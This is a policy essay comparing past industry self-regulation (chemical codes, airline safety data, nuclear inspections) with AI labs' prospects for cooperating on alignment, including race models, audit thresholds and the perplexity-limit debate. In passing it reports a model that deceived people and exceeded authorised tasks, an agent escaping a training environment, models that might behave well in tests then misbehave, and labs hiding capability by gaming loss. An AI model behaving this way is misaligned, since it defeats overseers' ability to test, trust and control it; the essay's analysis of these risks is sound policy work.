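King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that American factories have to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

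Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. The researchers divided each release by the amount that a company must report if it spills it. A thousand pounds of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as 1,000, while the same weight of rubbing alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds, counted as 0.2. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. If a plant's predicted score was 500 and its actual score was 600, it was 100 worse than expected. If a year later the figures were 450 and 530, the gap had shrunk to 80, so the plant had improved relative to similar ones. (The study also standardised these gaps and averaged them across each company's plants.)

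The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than expected for their size and type of production. After joining, they improved no faster than other companies, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

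Some of this has innocent explanations. Members may have reported their pollution more completely in the early years, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure accidents or emergency planning, which the programme also covered. Members and non-members together cut the industry's weighted emissions by nearly half. But a company could join, gain some protection from public criticism and then do no more than its competitors. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen," because the programme made good and bad companies look alike.

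The commission on the BP spill was more favourable, citing a later analysis that found executives of leading companies had pressed laggards to adopt the codes. Both findings could be right, since a company can adopt a code without cutting its emissions faster. The industry seems to have accepted part of the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, citing a federal report, that the study had helped improve the programme (Tuck School of Business).

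### Airlines and their safety data

U.S. airlines needed protection as well as pressure before they would share data about their own mistakes. In 1996 two crashes ten weeks apart killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within ten years. That autumn the government and the industry formed a joint team to study the causes of accidents and recommend remedies.

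The airlines did not begin pooling their flight data until October 2007, eleven years after the crashes, when seven of them joined the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. They had reason to be careful, because after an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge ordered the company to give its internal safety data to the lawyers suing it, according to AviationPros' *More Protection?*. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) set out rules for keeping such data confidential. A Department of Transportation rule also stopped the FAA from using airlines' own flight data to punish them, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

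An outside contractor now removes the airlines' names and combines the data, so each airline can compare itself with the average without seeing a competitor's figures. More than 220 operators take part. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, which also credits new aircraft and regulations. Most of that decade came before the data-sharing program, ASIAS, so the joint team deserves more of the credit than the shared data.

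Sharing data did not prevent the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near that airport since February 2020. The airline took part in the data-sharing program ASIAS and checked the program's figures every month, but it could not see the most useful data, the measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other. ASIAS could obtain some of those measurements but did not actively monitor them. The army did not take part in the program. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the official accident report, concluded that there were warning signs, but that limited access to the data and limited use of it had hidden the risk.

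### What outside enforcement added

Accidents led these industries to cooperate because the damage spread to companies that had done nothing wrong. How quickly and deeply they cooperated also depended on who could punish them. The utilities faced a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that could raise their premiums. The chemical association had no such regulator or insurer backing its codes, and antitrust law limited how far its members could penalise each other.

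King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders," who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. The commission gave two examples of what can happen without them. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed." American power companies avoided regulation of their toxic coal ash by following a voluntary plan. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

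Reactor start-ups may soon test how much INPO's strength depended on its members' circumstances. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor have been reluctant to join. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme for such reactors, Natura Resources, was taking part in INPO's scheme for suppliers (Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). At the same time, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman trusted the industry's own safety culture. Some start-ups said it was too early to commit, and most have never operated a reactor, so they have no insurance discount to gain yet. An accident at one of them would still damage the utilities that belong to INPO.

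## What do these cases imply for cooperation on alignment?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Labs can cooperate on it at little cost, by publishing research, or at great cost, by agreeing not to build their next model. In the earlier cases, the cost of the remedy to each member usually predicted the outcome better than the size of the threat did, so it helps to sort alignment work by cost too.

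| Kind of cooperation | Closest precedent | What a lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing failures and test sets | Airlines' pooled flight data | Some secrecy, and perhaps evidence that helps people sue it |
| Publishing methods | Microsoft's gift of PhotoDNA | Perhaps a technical lead |
| Common tests with outside audit | The nuclear utilities' inspections of one another | More secrecy, and sometimes an early release |
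| Agreeing to slow down or limit capability | The reserves that New York's banks required of each other | Sales of a better model |

A lab can share information about its failures, publish its methods and admit auditors while still selling its best model. These efforts resemble joint defence, but the danger comes from the labs' own products rather than an outside attacker. Agreeing to limit capability is mutual restraint, and none of the ten technology cases produced a lasting limit on what rivals could sell.

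### Failures, methods and audits

The labs already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. They may find it harder to admit that a model lied to its testers, because that could drive away customers or help a plaintiff. Airlines had the same worry until they got legal protection and anonymity. Anonymity would protect the labs less, because there are only a handful of leading ones and a description of what a model can do would often identify its maker. The labs would probably need legal protection more.

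A list of abuse images works just as well when every platform has it, but a shared set of alignment tests may not. If a lab trains its model on the tests, the model may learn to pass them without behaving any better elsewhere. A neutral party would have to keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly.

Publishing methods is easier, and rivals already do some of it together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait, such as deceptiveness, more common during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. The broader research agenda is Apollo's own, so the paper is not an agreement between the labs. But some alignment methods also make a model more useful,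 and a lab has more reason to keep those to itself.

Audits have gone further than the sharing of failures, but commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from them. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access and the right to publish their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to trust METR's judgement. This was less of a problem for the nuclear inspectors because the utilities hardly competed.

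Anthropic plans to keep admitting outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators that Amodei promised in September will come from several organisations. They will track how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Apollo has announced a pilot of similar embedded evaluations at OpenAI. If the labs set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it could turn these separate arrangements into a common one.

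### How much misalignment do the labs already pay for?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

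No rival had promised to do the same. In the worked example, a firm acts alone when the industry bears more than 0.6 of the harm, and the labs may well bear more than that for this sort of misalignment. A company that pays an agent to do its accounts will stop paying if the agent lies about the results. OpenAI had also just caused the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident would have brought more lawsuits and worse publicity. OpenAI probably gave up little, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

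But customers can punish only the misalignment they notice. A model might behave well in every test and for every customer, then misbehave once it has the opportunity. Until then its misalignment costs its maker nothing, and afterwards most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Strict liability would not fully solve this, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a lab worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a 0.05 share. Unless other labs had to contribute, that would be the whole industry's share, well below the 0.12 at which even all five firms acting together would profit from prevention.

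Lab executives also have a personal motive to prevent a disaster. Those who believe a misaligned AI could kill them or their families have reason to take the risk seriously even if it doesn't threaten the company's share price. This motive gets stronger as the imagined disaster gets worse, while the share of the harm that the company bears financially gets smaller. But the motive depends on how likely executives think the disaster is, and one who puts the risk at 1 percent may want much less caution than one who puts it at 30 percent.

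### What models of an AI race predict

Even executives who fear disaster may race if they expect their rivals to. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

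How careful the teams are depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team.

Safety can't exceed 1, so any higher result counts as 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

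| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information does too, since teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But real labs know roughly how good their own models are, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison. They show that publishing every team's capability lowers the risk, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. When enmity (e) is 1, the two rows are equal, so publishing makes no difference on average.

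The model has one race with one winner, and the teams can't make agreements. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered agreements in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. They listed five things that make it easier for companies to cooperate:

- trust that the others will cooperate
- a large gain if everybody does
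- a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't
- a small gain for a company that cheats
- a large loss if nobody cooperates

The third condition is easy to meet when labs share methods, since a lab that publishes one loses little if its rivals publish nothing, but much harder to meet for a limit on capability, since a lab that stops training while others continue may lose its lead. To make cooperation more likely, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested joint research, more openness to oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about what rivals are doing.

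Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman took a more optimistic view of the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about the United States and China rather than companies. They assumed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. They argued that, under those assumptions, a race could provoke a war or end with nobody in control of the AI, so each government should prefer that neither side races. They called this a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it is confident the other will.

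The main disagreement behind the debate on pauses is whether a lab would gain by breaking a limit that its rivals are keeping. A lab that would rather comply needs only good evidence that its rivals are complying too. If it would still gain by cheating, as a music-player maker would have gained by letting its players accept copied songs, there must also be a penalty.

### When would a limit hold?

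Suppose the five firms in the worked example agree on a limit. A firm that breaks it gains 40, but if the others find out, it loses 100 in customers, fines or access to something it needs. If p is the chance of detection, a firm that cheats gains 40 − 100p on average, so the limit holds only if p exceeds 0.4. This threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so a change in either can shift it a lot.

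| Gain from cheating | Cost of exposure | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 30 | No chance is high enough |
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 |

False accusations make the limit even harder to enforce. If auditors wrongly accuse an honest firm with probability q, that firm loses 100q on average, and the limit holds only if p − q exceeds 0.4. Auditors who catch 60 percent of cheats but also accuse 25 percent of honest firms would not deter cheating, because the difference is only 0.35.

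The gain from cheating may also rise while the limit is in force. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) models how AI capabilities would develop under several kinds of slowdown. If researchers keep finding better training methods that their company is not allowed to use, the improvements pile up, and a company that breaks the agreement can catch up very quickly. Somebody could also leak or steal the improvements. Almost every proposal for slowing down has some version of this problem, known as an overhang. In the table above, an overhang could move a firm from the first row to the last even if the auditors and the penalty stayed the same.

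New York's banks could expel a member they caught, cutting it off from the clearing house certificates it might badly need in the next panic. The nuclear inspectors could report a plant to a regulator with the power to close it. A lab caught exceeding an agreed limit today would face bad press and possibly a lawsuit. OpenAI faced both after the Hugging Face break-in and still released a new top model four months later.

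### The argument over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits that auditors might be able to measure. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a shared measure.

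To calculate perplexity, a developer shows the model text it did not see in training and records the probability it gave each word before seeing it. Suppose it gave three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Those correspond to 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. The model did about as well as if it had chosen between four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better. In practice, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers usually quote the average surprise, called the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

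OpenAI also published its own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki wanted labs to promise not to pass a common limit until they could better understand and monitor their models, and to check one another's safety claims. He acknowledged that the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

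Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and explained three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises these drawbacks.

Perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's perplexity scores over time also support Kaplan on this point. According to thezvi, they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three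 years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI released until late 2025.

Kaplan also warned that labs could make their models' loss look worse while barely weakening the models. For example, a model might give every word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Its developer could then train it to give one word in every hundred a probability of about one in two billion, or 31 bits of surprise. The loss would rise to 0.99 + 0.31 = 1.3 bits, making the model look clearly weaker, though it would predict the other 99 percent of the text as well as before. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that at once. To catch subtler tricks, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities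 the company had hidden.

Even honest auditors would find some changes hard to classify, which makes false accusations likely. A lab might have good technical reasons to divide text into tokens differently or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

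Kaplan's remaining worry was that limiting the first stage of training would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as performance.

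Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections and would still adopt the limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and the labs to improve the rules over time. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a common set of text for testing every lab's models. They would prefer a version that also restricts progress in training methods, to keep the overhang small.

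### How far are the labs likely to get?

These cases offer some hope for cooperation on alignment. Without any agreement between the labs, OpenAI held back a model, paused some of its most advanced work, and published figures it knew would help competitors. Anthropic responded with its own figures within two weeks. The email providers cooperated without ever sharing their filters. There are also only a few leading labs, compared with the 50 or 60 banks that policed each other in New York, and some labs have begun to let outsiders work inside them. An auditor with that access would not need to catch every breach, and in the worked example catching four in ten is nearly enough. The auditor could also report a breach without revealing the lab's methods, since METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

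A sceptic would answer that no lab has yet given up anything under a common rule. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Kaplan's objections are reasonable, but so were many of the objections to Sender ID, and the email providers took until 2024 to enforce a common rule. The labs may not have that long, since Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. A limit kept by two or three labs would also lose much of its value once others caught up, and the Frontier Model Forum's director put the American lead at four to six months.

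The evidence that labs can cooperate is strongest for sharing, publishing and auditing. Labs already do some of this, and the earlier cases suggest they can continue. The evidence is weaker for limits, mainly because there is for now no penalty for breaking them. Better auditing can make violations easier to detect, but it does little if a lab that is caught loses less than it gained. Even if the law allowed labs to agree on a limit, customers, insurers or governments would have to make breaking it expensive. Amodei called in September for labs to agree on standards and limits, and part of his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) covers principles for legislation.
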